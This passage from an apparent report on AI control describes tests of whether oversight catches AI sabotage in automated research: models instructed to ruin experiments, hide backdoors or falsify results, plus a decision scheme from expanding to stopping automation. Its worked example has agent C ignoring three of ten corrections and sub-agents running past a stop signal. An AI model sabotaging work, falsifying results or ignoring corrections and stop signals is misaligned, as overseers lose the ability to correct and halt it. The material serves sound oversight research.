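One test checks whether oversight would catch sabotage. An organisation instructs or trains a model to ruin experiments, hide backdoors in code or falsify test results in a copy of its real systems. It then measures the percentage of these actions that its safeguards detect, overall and for each kind of task. This is a harder test than planting faults, because the model can try to hide what it does. At the firm, an outsider might have C hide a weakness in 20 changes. If D, the monitor and the engineers catch 15, the detection rate is 75 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 53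 to 89 per cent.

Chan and colleagues rate the feasibility of this exercise as only low to moderate, since the copy has to mirror the real workflow. The result also doesn't show whether a model would attempt sabotage without being told to, so a firm whose defences prove weak may never face a real attempt. A good score shows only that the defences worked against the tricks the testers tried.

The other metric, the retrospective on defects, could also help a company check its monitor. The company records how closely people and AI reviewed a random sample of AI-generated work, how serious any defects were and when someone found them. It then compares defect rates and time to discovery across levels of review.

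Suppose the firm reviewed 3,000 changes last year and later found defects in 9 of them, or 0.3 per cent. Among the 7,000 unreviewed changes, it found 51, or 0.7 per cent. This suggests that review helps, but the engineers chose the riskiest changes to review, so the comparison may understate the benefit. The comparison also leaves out undetected defects. Chan and colleagues consider this the most laborious of their oversight metrics. Humans and AI both contribute to much of the work, and people can disagree about what counts as a defect in a scientific analysis.

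Another proposal is to record real incidents in which an AI tried to subvert the work, how people detected each one, and whether it looked deliberate or came from a misunderstanding. A low count is hard to interpret, because it could mean either that few attempts occurred or that some went undetected. It would be easier to start by listing which actions AI systems may take with each level of human approval, including none. Comparing this year's list with last year's would show how much authority a company has handed over, even if each step seemed small.

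Chan and colleagues don't say at what level any of these metrics should halt the work. They recommend reading the metrics together, and would worry if AI took part in more high-stakes decisions while defects in its work also increased. Bodkin and colleagues regard the missing threshold as a serious gap, and note that Anthropic and OpenAI, which publish similar metrics, haven't said what values would make them limit automation either.

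### From results to a decision

The following scheme is original and draws on the tests above. It is not an established standard, and nobody has tried it in practice. Its thresholds are judgements, and a firm should tighten them for work with higher stakes.

| Decision | Results | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Expand | All five abilities pass twice in a row on the chain as it now runs, and the lower end of the range for planted faults is above 80 per cent | Add work or permissions one step at a time |
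| Hold | All five pass, but one result is weak or older than the last change to the chain | Keep the same size and test again |
| Restrict | At least one ability fails, but a stop signal still ends all work that could affect outsiders | Withdraw the permissions that depend on the failed ability |
| Stop | People can't establish what is running, or work that affects outsiders continues after the signal | Shut the chain down until it passes a new drill |

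The worst test result determines whether the system counts as under control, because a high score on one ability can't make up for the lack of another. For example, engineers who can explain every run but can't stop one could describe the damage as it happened but not prevent it.

The firm's results fall under "restrict". Marsh could explain fewer than half of the reasons, C ignored three of ten corrections, and 30 sub-agents kept running after the stop signal. Because those sub-agents could only search code and run tests, the firm doesn't have to shut everything down. It could bar C from starting sub-agents until the signal reaches them, and have D check for late corrections before each release. It could also reduce the number of daily changes until the engineers can explain the ones they accept. The lower end of the firm's range for planted faults, 69 per cent, would rule out expansion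 even if everything else passed.

Fixed thresholds can mislead. Bodkin and colleagues cite a survey of 25 AI researchers, some of whom doubted that anyone could define useful red lines for automated AI research. One argued that the more concrete a line is, the less it relates to the underlying risk. People can also learn to pass a test without getting better at the work, for example by recognising the style of the engineer who plants the faults. Changing the faults and the people who write them makes this harder, but a good score still becomes weaker evidence the longer a firm relies on the test.

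A single passed test is also a weak basis for handing over much more work. Reid and colleagues raise the possibility of treating an agent more like an apprentice, whose responsibilities grow as evidence builds up. They note, however, that nobody can hold an AI answerable for its actions as they could an apprentice. Under the scheme, Marsh and her colleague therefore remain responsible at every step, and the firm can take back a permission as easily as it gave it.

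Running all the tests once a quarter would take the engineers about 73 hours. Writing and reviewing planted faults would take 37 or 38 of those hours, the reconstruction tests 15, the stop drill 4, and fault injection and restoration 16. The engineers have about 375 hours of review time a quarter, so testing would use nearly a fifth of it and leave more of C's changes unread. If the firm can't spare that much time, it should start with the stop drill, which takes the least time and could reveal the most dangerous failure.
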